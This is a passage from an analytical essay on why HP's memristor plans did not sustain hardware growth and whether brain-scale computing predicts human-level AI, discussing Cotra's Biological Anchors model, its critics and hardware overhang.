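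HP also told eWeek that handheld devices could have ten times as much built-in memory within five years. At one doubling every two years, memory would have grown 5.7-fold in that time without memristors, so memristors would have added a factor of 1.8, or about 20 months of growth.

Most of these claims concern a chip's density or capability, not its price. If a second layer of memory doubles both a chip's capacity and its cost, the cost per gigabyte stays the same. Williams did make one claim about price, telling Communications of the ACM that HP could make memristor memory with twice the capacity of flash "at any price point", which is a single doubling of capacity for the same money.

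A single improvement also doesn't sustain growth. Suppose transistors had stopped shrinking in 2020 and a memristor chip 32 times as good had gone on sale the same year. Computers would have immediately reached the level expected for 2030, then stayed there unless engineers kept improving the memristors.

In Vogler's account, Williams planned to keep shrinking memristors long after the industry had stopped shrinking transistors, perhaps putting 5-nanometre memristors on top of 45-nanometre transistors. According to Chemistry World's *Titanium oxide film ends four-decade quest for basic circuit component*, chip makers then hoped to get transistors down to about 20 nanometres, while Williams had built memristors at 15 and thought he could reach 4. Going from 20 to 4 nanometres fits 25 times as many components into the same area, which is equivalent to a little over nine years of Moore's law.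 This is probably the best justification for "another decade". But factories would have needed a way to print wires 4 nanometres wide, and difficulty in printing small features was already helping to hold back transistors.

### Cheap artificial brains

Some people expected memristors to do much more than continue Moore's law. When HP showed in April 2010 that memristors could do logic, Chua said that the "flood gate" was open for commercial computers that work like human brains, according to R&D World's *Memristor could Enable Memory Chip Computation*. He was more cautious the next year, when he told Communications of the ACM that intelligent machines would come "in the next 50 years, not the next 10".

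Versace and Chandler's project, MoNETA, was the most direct attempt. They wanted their software to model a whole mammalian brain. In a passage that OSnews quotes, they admitted that nobody yet knew how to build such a system, but thought memristors had brought it closer by making the hardware small and able to run on very little power. The group tested an early version in simulation, as a virtual rat that had to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. The powerful, cheap systems they expected within five years did not appear, and Versace went on to run Neurala, which sells AI software for ordinary processors.

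DARPA's SyNAPSE programme did produce a large brain-like chip, IBM's TrueNorth, but the chip stores its synapses in ordinary transistor memory. Modha, who led the work, said in Scientific American's *The Billion-Dollar Race to Reinvent the Computer Chip* that his team had also believed at first that it needed a new kind of component. The team then found that rearranging ordinary transistors gave much larger gains with less trouble.

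In 2011 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, estimated what a complete artificial brain would cost. He allowed one memristor for each of about 10^14 synapses. Memristor chips would have to compete with flash, so he assumed they would cost about the same, $2 a gigabyte and soon $1. At $1 a gigabyte, 200 terabytes would cost $200,000. Neurons take about a thousandth of a second to respond and silicon circuits switch billions of times a second, so he thought such a brain could run a million times faster than a human one. He assumed the fast version would use a megawatt of power and cost millions of dollars.

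He was too pessimistic about storage. By 2023 flash cost less than ten cents a gigabyte, so 200 terabytes cost under $20,000. But flash chips only store data, and Cannell's price doesn't include the extra circuits needed to compute with it. Even at $10 each, the 25 million HERMES chips needed to hold 10^14 weights would cost $250 million.

The speed is harder to achieve than the price. A brain uses 20 watts, so a brain running a million times faster with the same energy per signal would use 20 megawatts. Cannell's one-megawatt machine would have to be 20 times as efficient as the brain. At TrueNorth's 2.5 picojoules per synaptic operation, the machine would need 250 megawatts.

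Distance is a problem too. Signals take roughly ten milliseconds to cross the brain, so a machine running a million times faster would have to carry them across in ten nanoseconds. Light travels only two metres through glass fibre in that time, so the machine would have to fit into a space about that size. Cannell saw that communication would be difficult, but hoped that optical links would handle it. He put the traffic between brain regions at 100 gigabits a second, or 10^17 bits a second in the fast version. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that went on sale in 2024, moves about 10^15 bits a second between its chips, so it would take about a hundred racks to match that figure.

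Cannell also assumed that researchers would understand every circuit of the cortex well enough to copy it. Memristors do not contribute to that understanding. Neurons grow new connections and lose old ones, while the wires in a crossbar are fixed at manufacture.

About twelve years later, Cannell wrote that memristors "were overhyped and crashed", though he thought they might still succeed. AI companies had built clusters of GPUs instead.

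### The product that never came

At the end of August 2010, HP agreed to develop memristor memory with Hynix (now SK hynix), a South Korean manufacturer of flash and DRAM. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Nano Switches that Store More Data Head to Market* (2010), production was to start in 2013. In its own announcement, SK hynix (2010) gave no date but said the memory might replace flash and even serve as DRAM or a hard drive.

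Williams was still confident a year later, in October 2011, when Slashdot's *HP To Introduce Flash Memory Replacement In 2013* quoted him as planning a rival to flash within eighteen months and a competitor for DRAM by 2015. He wanted to replace SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, next.

People outside HP were more doubtful. Jim McGregor, an industry analyst, told TechNewsWorld that one could probably double or triple any such estimate. In Slashdot's *HP Backs Memristor Mass Production* (2010), Steve Furber of the University of Manchester agreed that memristors were simple enough to build in layers but suspected that some of the manufacturing problems were not yet known. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, told Communications of the ACM to be "very suspicious" of anyone who promotes a memory technology before building a large memory chip.

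A talk by Nickel (2012), in *Memristors*, shows that HP and Hynix were still working on proof-of-concept devices in August 2012. Later that year the launch slipped from summer 2013 to the end of 2013 at the earliest, according to eeNews Europe's *HP, Hynix delay memristor debut*. Williams attributed the delay to commercial timing, because memristors would take sales from Hynix's own flash. This may well be true, but it also suggests that memristor memory was not much better or cheaper than flash, since a company with a far better product would have gained more sales from its competitors than it lost from its existing products.

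Neither company ever sold the product. Tripling HP's three years, as McGregor suggested, gives 2019, and that date passed as well.

HP also planned to use memristors in a new kind of computer called the Machine, which it announced in 2014. Ordinary computers copy data back and forth between fast DRAM, which loses its contents without power, and slower permanent storage. HP wanted to replace both with one large pool of memristor memory and connect it to the processors with light. Scientific American's 2015 article described how this could speed up computers without smaller transistors. That same year, HP said its prototype would use DRAM instead. In 2017, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which kept the project when HP split, showed a version with 160 terabytes of DRAM. It never sold the Machine as a product, though it used some of the ideas in large servers. Williams left for Texas A&M University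 in 2018.

### Optane reached the market and failed there

Intel got further with a related technology. It and the memory maker Micron announced 3D XPoint in 2015 and described it as the first new category of memory since flash in 1989, according to TechPowerUp. Outside engineers who took the chips apart found phase-change cells in a crossbar. OFweek (2011) had reported Williams saying that he regarded phase-change memory as a memristor-type device, so by his definition Intel was about to mass-produce memristors.

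Intel sold the memory as Optane from 2017. It was much faster than flash and cheaper than DRAM, and it kept its data without power. Even so, Micron gave up on it in 2021, and Intel followed in 2022, writing off $559 million of inventory.

The main problem was price. Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics* had predicted that 3D XPoint would lower costs by another factor of ten or more, partly through stacking. But the manufacturer has to print the wires for each layer of a crossbar separately. If the circuits underneath cost $1 and each layer of cells costs 50 cents, a one-layer chip costs $1.50 per layer and a four-layer chip costs 75 cents per layer. The cost per layer stays above 50 cents however many layers the chip has.

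Flash makers found a cheaper way to stack cells. They deposit dozens of layers, then etch holes through all of them at once, creating a cell wherever a hole crosses a layer. In 2017, when the first Optane chips had two layers of cells, flash chips had 64. Intel also needed large sales to lower its costs, but it couldn't get them without low prices. Any memristor memory that competes with flash or DRAM will have the same difficulty.

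### Where RRAM is used now

RRAM reached the market in 2013, the year HP had planned for. Panasonic started mass-producing microcontrollers, the simple computers inside appliances and sensors, with 64 kilobytes of RRAM.

Larger versions are now in regular commercial use. By 2025 Nordic Semiconductor was selling a wireless chip, the nRF54L15, with 1.5 megabytes of RRAM for programs and data. Infineon chose RRAM for a family of car controllers that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. These companies are replacing the flash on the same chip as the processor. Such flash becomes difficult and expensive to make when the transistors beside it are smaller than about 28 nanometres. RRAM fits into the wiring above the transistors and needs only a few extra manufacturing steps.

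The chips in this market hold far less data than the ones HP meant to replace. In 2025 SK hynix began mass-producing flash chips that hold 2 trillion bits, about 170,000 times as many as Nordic's. IEEE, the engineers' association, still describes RRAM as a "candidate" for closing the speed gap between DRAM and flash.

Computing with memristors is further behind. In 2020 Jack Kendall of the start-up Rain Neuromorphics and Suhas Kumar of Hewlett Packard Labs predicted that brain-like computing would be widespread as early as the middle of the decade, according to AIP Publishing's *Reinventing the Computer* (2020). They expected memristors to make much of it possible. As of late 2026, brain-like computing isn't widespread. The largest brain-like systems, such as Intel's Hala Point, are research machines, and nearly all large AI models run on GPUs and similar digital chips. Kendall's company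 turned to digital in-memory computing. "As early as" allows for a later date, but an optimistic forecaster in 2020 would have expected at least a substantial market by now.

### How hardware kept improving

Transistors kept shrinking for longer than many people in about 2010 expected, but manufacturers had to change their shape. In older transistors, an electrode called the gate controls the current from above. As transistors got smaller, more current leaked past it. In 2012 Intel started selling chips in which the current flows through a raised fin with the gate on three sides. Samsung began making transistors with the gate on all four sides in 2022, and TSMC followed in 2025.

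Manufacturers also needed to print smaller patterns. They had been using ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and printing the finest layers in several steps. From about 2019 they used extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, for the most difficult layers. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines, took decades to develop them.

The table compares two Nvidia processors for scientific computing and AI, one from the year of HP's announcement and one from twelve years later. The H100's price is the approximate figure used earlier.

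| | Tesla C2050, 2010 | H100, 2022 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 3 billion | 80 billion | 27 |
| FLOP/s at 32 bits | 1.03 × 10^12 | 6.7 × 10^13 | 65 |
| FLOP/s at the best precision for AI | 1.03 × 10^12 (32-bit) | 9.9 × 10^14 (16-bit) | 960 |
| Memory bandwidth | 144 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 23 |
| Maximum power | 238 W | 700 W | 3 |
| Price | $2,500 | $30,000 | 12 |

The H100 is about one and a half times as large, so transistor density rose about 17-fold. That is a doubling roughly every three years, which means Moore's law slowed but did not stop.

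Price-performance depends heavily on precision. At 32 bits, the H100 does only 5.4 times as much per dollar as the older chip, a doubling every five years. At 16 bits, it does 80 times as much, a doubling every 23 months. Most of the improvement in price-performance for AI developers therefore came from shorter numbers and the circuits Nvidia built to multiply them. Nvidia's profit margins were also higher in 2022, so manufacturing costs per operation must have fallen faster than prices.

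At an engineering conference in 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented figures in which the cost per transistor stopped falling around 2012, with the 28-nanometre generation. If he is right, transistors have been getting denser without getting cheaper for more than a decade. Michael Mayberry of Intel told Scientific American in 2015 that the industry's real aim was lower "cost per function". Chipmakers can lower that cost by changing the design as well as by shrinking the parts.

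Memory improved mostly through stacking. High-bandwidth memory stacks several DRAM chips and connects them with thousands of vertical wires. It sits next to the processor in the same package, so the connection is short and very wide. SK hynix made the first such memory in 2013, the same year its memristor chips were due. The H100 uses five stacks. High-bandwidth memory offers an advantage close to the one Williams expected from putting memristors on the processor, but it raised bandwidth 23-fold over twelve years, while he had in mind a thousandfold gain in performance.

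Putting several chips into one package also gets around the limit on the size of a single chip. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, joins two chips of about 104 billion transistors each to work as one processor. This doubles the number of transistors per processor again, but the buyer still pays for twice as much silicon.

Progress in flash, the technology that memristors were supposed to replace, had the largest effect on HP's plan. In early 2013 SanDisk and Toshiba presented an experimental RRAM chip that held 32 gigabits in 131 square millimetres. Later that year Samsung began producing stacked flash chips that held 128 gigabits in 133 square millimetres. RRAM would have needed four times its density to match flash, and HP had aimed for twice the density of flash. By 2024 Samsung's densest flash held about 28 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with just under one in 2013. That 30-fold gain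 is close to the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law requires.

Most of these improvements can't go on forever. Nvidia can't halve the length of its numbers many more times, since its chips already use 4 bits for some work. Hardware growth since 2010 has been a series of limited gains that happened to arrive one after another, and memristors could have provided one of them. The argument that memristors offered only a single gain is therefore weaker than it first seems. Memristors didn't contribute because other technologies delivered similar gains sooner and at a lower price.

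### The case that memristors are only late

Williams compared the memristor with the transistor, which he said was mainly an academic curiosity for almost ten years, until it reached the market in hearing aids in 1956. The comparison is slightly too favorable to memristors, because companies were already selling hearing aids with transistors by 1953, about five years after Bell Labs announced the invention. But extreme ultraviolet lithography did take decades to get from the laboratory to the factory, and for much of that time it would have been easy to call it a failure.

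RRAM's current position is a better reason for patience than historical comparisons. TSMC now mass-produces RRAM, so engineers are learning how to make it reliably and customers are paying for the improvements. Embedded RRAM can also improve gradually in a market where flash has largely stopped competing, whereas in 2010 HP had to promise a product that would beat flash immediately.

Processor makers also need denser memory more than they used to. The SRAM cells on TSMC's main 3-nanometre process are the same size as on the 5-nanometre process before it, although the logic transistors shrank. Most of the cost of storing a large AI model comes from memory that the computer reads constantly and rarely rewrites, a kind of memory hardly anyone needed in 2010. RRAM suits this use because reading wears out its cells much less than writing does.

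Flash makers have noticed the same opportunity. In 2025 SanDisk and SK hynix agreed to develop high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash chips beside the processor as high-bandwidth memory stacks DRAM. They intend it for AI models whose weights seldom change, and SanDisk planned the first samples for the second half of 2026. If it works, memristors will again have to beat a cheaper technology that already has factories and customers.

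## Whether brain-scale hardware is enough for human-level AI

By several estimates, hardware has already reached the brain's computing power, and it got there without memristors. What follows for AI depends on the argument's fourth premise, that hardware of this size brings human-level AI within reach. People have used that premise to claim three different things:

- Necessity: nobody can build a human-level AI with less hardware than this.
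- Sufficiency: once the hardware exists, human-level AI follows with little delay.
- Easier search: more hardware helps researchers find the right algorithms, but they may still take a long time.

If brain-scale hardware is necessary, the date it arrives is the earliest possible date for human-level AI. If it is sufficient, that date is also close to the latest. If it only makes the search easier, a forecaster has to estimate separately how long the search will take.

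### Forecasts that allowed time for the software

In the 2009 post where he argued that more hardware would make the search easier, Legg also thought human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, the year he had been naming for a decade. His mean estimate was 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s, and his 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036.

Legg also guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models good enough to do the work of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. That was a reasonable guess, since OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, was a general-purpose model of text, though it used the transformer, a network design that didn't exist in 2009. His main forecast is still open. The year 2025 passed without an AI that most researchers accept as human-level, but Legg had predicted that sceptics would deny human-level AI when it came, and his range has ten years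 left.

In 2012, Demski estimated a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2017, 50% by 2027 and 90% by 2062. He expected hardware capable of simulating a brain to become widely available in the 2020s. He thought human-level AI would need less hardware than that, but that software might lag behind the hardware by 5 to 10 years. He admitted that he had doubled and halved his estimates within the few minutes he spent on them.

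If human-level AI arrives 5 to 10 years after brain-scale hardware, the forecast date depends heavily on which hardware is counted. A supercomputer reached Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, which would put human-level AI between 2013 and 2018. Counting from when $1,000 buys that much computing power, in 2028 to 2033, would put it between 2033 and 2043.

Legg's and Demski's forecasts fit an old pattern. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and predictions that had already failed closely resembled recent ones. Legg's average date was 19 years ahead, and Demski's 50% date was 15 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular suspicion that forecasters choose dates just within their own lifetimes. They also reported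 that experts predicted much the same dates as everyone else, but Grace found in 2016 that this result came from a misread spreadsheet column, and they agreed.

Armstrong complained that people who forecast AI from Moore's law rarely explain why a computer with the brain's speed or memory should produce an AI. He and Sotala thought people could predict the results of steady work fairly well, but not the timing of new ideas. Chips had improved through steady work for decades, but nobody knew how many new ideas AI still needed.

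### Why training matters more than running

Forecasts of brain-scale hardware are mostly about the hardware needed to run a mind, which can be a small part of the problem, as GPT-3 shows. It has 175 billion weights, and producing one word fragment takes about two operations per weight, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. Producing ten fragments a second takes 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a few percent of what one V100 GPU can do, leaving aside memory.

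Training takes about three times as much computation per fragment as running the model, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each weight. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion fragments, so the total was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The finished model, running at ten fragments a second, would take more than 2,800 years to use that much computation.

A brain also needs training, and multiplying its speed by the length of childhood and youth gives a rough estimate of the computation involved. At 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP. Training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. Outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released a year later, are about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the brain's total.

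The estimated computation in a human lifetime is proportional to the estimate of the brain's speed. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-4's training used only a fifth of that. For each total, the table gives an example of a model that exceeded it, though not always the earliest.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Computation in 10^9 seconds (FLOP) | A model trained with more |
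|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | PaLM, 2022 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | xAI's Grok 4, 2025 (about 5 × 10^26) |
| 10^18 | 10^27 | none with a published estimate |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | none |

Developers rarely publish training compute totals now, so a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP may already exist. A site rated at 10^21 FLOP/s, like the largest in Epoch's count, could perform 10^27 FLOP in a month at 40% of its rated speed. At the same rate, 10^30 FLOP would take about 80 years.

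Passing the 10^24 mark produced systems that could discuss almost any subject, write short programs and pass many professional exams, but none that could take over a skilled adult's job. GPT-4, trained with twenty lifetimes' worth of computation, lost track of long tasks and could not keep learning from its own work the way a new employee does. Summarising measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that by February 2026 later models were working through tasks that take people hours and were close to handling tasks that take a full day.

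The totals are misleading partly because brains and language models use their computation differently. People read three or four words a second. At that speed, reading GPT-3's training text without a break would take about 2,000 years. A person who did nothing but read until age 32 would get through about 3.5 billion words, about 1/64 as many as GPT-3 was trained on. But a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^14 operations in the time it takes to read a word, about 200 times as many as GPT-3's training used per word. So the brain does far more computation on far less text, and nobody knows how to make a computer substitute computation for text at the same rate.

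The sum may also leave out most of the brain's training. In the comments on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), one reader objected that a newborn's brain is not blank, because evolution has in effect already trained it. Another replied that the genome is far too small to store what an adult knows. The human genome would fit in about 750 megabytes, while 10^14 synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. But 750 megabytes is plenty of room for a method of learning, which is what researchers still lack.

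### Cotra's Biological Anchors

In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra tried to turn this uncertainty into probabilities by estimating when a developer would be able to afford the computation to train a "transformative" AI model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every 2.5 years instead of every 25.

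Nobody knew how much training such a model would need, so she used six guesses, or anchors, most of them derived from Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. Each anchor is a wide range with a median, and she weighted each by how plausible she found it. The figures are for training with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it assumes the training resembles | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
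| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
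| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that all six are much too low.

The horizon is the amount of work a model has to do before its trainers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, the horizon is about a second of reading. For a model learning to run a research project, it might be months, and testing each change would then take enough compute to run the model for that long. Cotra considered the right horizon her largest source of uncertainty. In the table, the medians for the short and long horizons differ by a factor of 100,000.

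Her lifetime anchor is also 10,000 times higher than the 10^24 FLOP worked out above. She raised it partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than nature's, and partly because a low figure would have implied that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, had a good chance of being transformative. According to *Open Thread 422* on Alexander's blog, she compared technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and judged from this that technology was about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader, pointed out that these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, regardless of the state of machine learning.

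For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Some readers treated the resulting compute estimate as a safe upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* disputes this because evolution also needed a world for the animals to live in, and simulating that world could require far more computing resources than storing text or running an Atari game.

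Cotra projected three trends to turn an estimate of the FLOP required into a forecast of the year. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

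The medium horizon, for example, requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Cotra assumed that $1 billion was available for a training run in 2025, and that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. At her rates, a dollar buys four times as much computation by 2025 and algorithms are four times as efficient, so $1 billion does the work of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. After that, the three trends together multiply this figure by about 2.5 a year, so it reaches the requirement after another 19 years, in 2044.

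By then there is an even chance that the medium-horizon requirement has been met, which contributes half of its 30% weight, or 15 percentage points. The three lower anchors contribute another 30 points if developers have passed nearly all of their ranges. The total of 45% is close to Cotra's own estimate of 47% by 2050. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and she gave 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her estimate for 2036 ranges from 2% under more conservative assumptions to 45% under more aggressive ones.

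Two years later, Cotra's median was 2040, and her probability for 2036 had risen from 15% to 35% (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). One reason was that she had underestimated the computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. But at growth of 2.5 times a year, a factor of ten moves the forecast by only two and a half years. Her main reason was that an AI might only need to automate most of AI research, which would speed up the development of everything else. Such a model might also work with shorter horizons. So most of the ten-year shift came from a change in her view of what the AI has to do, while her estimate of the brain stayed the same.

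### Whether the brain can give a date

Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that better anchors could not fix the method. He wrote that the date of human-level AI depends on the computing power available, how knowledge of AI grows, and how much computing power an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but do not know the other two. In his view, the brain does not help, because it is a single example of a design nobody is copying.

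He compared computation with energy. A brain uses 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because people know less about it.

Yudkowsky also rejected the claim that human-level AI needs brain-scale hardware. Neurons are so slow that the brain can perform only about 100 steps in a row during a quick act of perception, so it does a huge number of things at once. A fast chip can do parallel work one step at a time, but slow parts working in parallel cannot always reproduce a long chain of steps. He was therefore confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain.

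Some of his readers thought he had been unfair to Moravec, who appears in the essay as a character predicting AI for 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Moravec's forecast for that year was for a $10 million supercomputer. The year 2010 was the early end of a range that ran to 2030.

Carl Shulman replied in the comments on the essay that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, and the number of people working on AI by only a few. He added that hardware also improves software indirectly, by letting researchers run more experiments and by making computation-heavy methods worth developing. If forecasters use inputs at all, he argued, they should use computing power, labour and time together, and give computing power the most attention because it has changed the most.

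This is a better answer to the point about energy than a closer study of the brain would be. AI has improved as developers used more computation, and that relationship can support a forecast of further progress even if brains work quite differently. But it doesn't show how much more AI must improve to reach human level, which the comparison with the brain was supposed to estimate.

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, doubted that labour mattered so little, since a constant number of researchers still produces a growing stock of algorithms. She asked whether any realistic amount of computing power would let Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested that the two views could be reconciled if every algorithm has a range in which more computation helps, and new algorithms are valuable mostly because they extend that range. In that case, progress would depend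 alternately on hardware and algorithms, and a graph of either one alone would make it look more important than it is.

### Which number went wrong

Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model added AI speeding up its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked some of the model's inputs against Epoch's figures for effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

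Alexander attributed most of the error in the forecasts to their estimates of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%, a factor of three. Correcting the growth rates moved Davidson's median to 2030.

Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and the target at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it from 2020 takes just under 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, which gives about 2042, but less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the estimate for algorithms, while keeping the original estimates for spending and prices, gives about 2033.

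Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source measured how much less computation image-recognition programs needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, and found that the requirement halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could not optimise for it directly. Using the measured rate would have brought the date forward only to about 2038. Alexander thought the larger problem was that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find. The three recent estimates for language models collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) are much faster, with the requirement halving every six to eight months.

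Some critics had noticed this weakness earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly objected that the model restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, but added that Cotra had based her algorithm forecast on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster, and criticised the model for treating such rates as fixed numbers when they were highly uncertain. His version of the model, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, gave 2036 as the median date by which enough computation would be available.

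Alexander concluded that the method had mostly worked. No new approach had replaced the scaling of neural networks, though Yudkowsky had thought one might. He had been right, however, to expect AI before 2050. The choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the high and low ones balanced out and left the result close to what a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would give by itself.

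A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky had published his essay, rejected this defence. The commenter argued that averaging helps when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but that Cotra's anchors came from a process that was no longer connected to the question, and that the worms were a sign of this. The commenter compared it to an economist who averages a growth forecast based on the Second Coming with one based on an alien landing, and said that a sensible result would be no reason to trust the economist.

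The reply also disputed the claim that nothing fundamental had changed. Since 2024, developers have improved models by letting them do more computation while they answer, known as test-time compute. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 probably used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only two and a half times GPT-4's total, but was still much more capable. This is the kind of surprise Yudkowsky said would spoil a forecast. One commenter answered that test-time compute changes less than it seems to, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person to do the work.

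The reply has the better argument about method. Alexander tests the corrected model by comparing its date of 2030 with the expectations of people in the field, who have been watching the same growth in computation. The dates could therefore match even if the model is wrong about how much computation transformative AI requires. The corrections replace guesses about growth with measurements, but that requirement is as much a guess as it was in 2020. Cotra's work does hold up as an account of why AI kept improving, though that account doesn't depend on her comparison with the brain.

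### When hardware waits for software

If the algorithms arrive long after the hardware, the result is the hardware overhang that Shulman and Sandberg described. Human-level AI would then come with little warning, because faster computers bring it hardly any closer until someone finds the missing idea.

Today's hardware would make such an overhang very large. Suppose someone found an algorithm that ran at 10^15 FLOP/s and learned as efficiently as a brain. The largest site, running at 40% of its rated 10^21 FLOP/s, could complete a lifetime's training of 10^24 FLOP in about 40 minutes. It could then run a million copies at its full rated speed. Memory would limit how much the copies could differ, because the site can store only about a thousand separate sets of synapses at 100 terabytes each.

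AI has not followed this pattern so far. Since 2012, developers have usually trained their best models on close to the largest machines they could afford, and the models have improved steadily enough to fit trend lines to their progress. Hardware did not sit idle for long, because existing algorithms could use it. There may still be an overhang, with hardware already sufficient for much better algorithms that no one has found. The gap in how efficiently brains and language models learn from text suggests that better algorithms exist.

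There can be surplus hardware even when the software isn't late. Shulman and Sandberg expected little room for copies in that case, but they were considering the compute needed to run a system, not to train it. If a system needs far more compute to train than to run, its developer will have far more hardware than one copy needs. If OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in 30 days, its computers would have delivered 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, enough to run about 35,000 copies at ten tokens a second. So a large population of AIs soon after the first, one of the main effects of an overhang, is possible even if the hardware didn't arrive long before the software.

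Test-time compute reduces this surplus. If a model writes 1,000 fragments of reasoning for each fragment the user sees, the same computers can serve about 35 users at that speed instead of 35,000. An early human-level AI that had to reason at such length could be scarce and expensive for a while, as Shulman and Sandberg originally thought.

### Which of the claims the record supports

The claim that brain-scale hardware is enough for human-level AI has held up badly. A supercomputer first reached 10^15 FLOP/s eighteen years ago, and more than four years ago a language model's training first used more computation than a brain running at that speed would do in a lifetime. The claim also does badly if the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, since Grok 4's training used about five lifetimes of computation at that speed. At 10^18 FLOP/s, the largest computing site could do a lifetime's computation in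 a month. Only estimates well above that leave the claim untested, and they come mostly from simulating neurons in detail, which AI developers aren't trying to do.

There is less evidence about whether brain-scale hardware is necessary. Without an undisputed human-level AI, nobody knows the smallest computer that could run one. Alexander's earlier essay, *Biological Anchors*, gives a reason to expect either answer. Human designers might do better than evolution's blind chance, but many biological processes are still far beyond human technology. GPT-3 could write fluently at a few trillion operations a second, well below most estimates for the brain, but writing is a small part of what a brain does. The training totals suggest that present methods need more computation than a brain does to reach the same skill, but they do not set a lower limit for better methods.

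The historical record best supports the easier-search view. Researchers had been using networks like AlexNet since the 1980s. In 2012 three researchers trained AlexNet, a larger version, for five or six days on a computer with two graphics cards, much like the PC in Legg's post. It beat every other entrant in the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They also needed 1.2 million labelled pictures and some new techniques. Training took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would do in about eight minutes. So the old idea had lacked hardware, and the amount it needed was unrelated to the size of a brain.

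Chess allows a more direct comparison, because old programs still run on new computers. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano described tests of Fritz, the program that won the world computer championship in 1995. A competitor with a modern program could have won that year on about a fiftieth of the computing budget. Running the old program on modern hardware would have cut the cost by well over a factor of 1,000, so by this measure hardware contributed much more. But the modern program is needed to play at the level of 2015, because the old one could hardly reach that level on any amount of hardware.

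Legg's argument covers the first of those results and Yudkowsky's the second. Someone in 1995 could have forecast the speed of computers in 2015 quite accurately without knowing how well they would play chess.

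## How far another decade of hardware growth would move AI timelines

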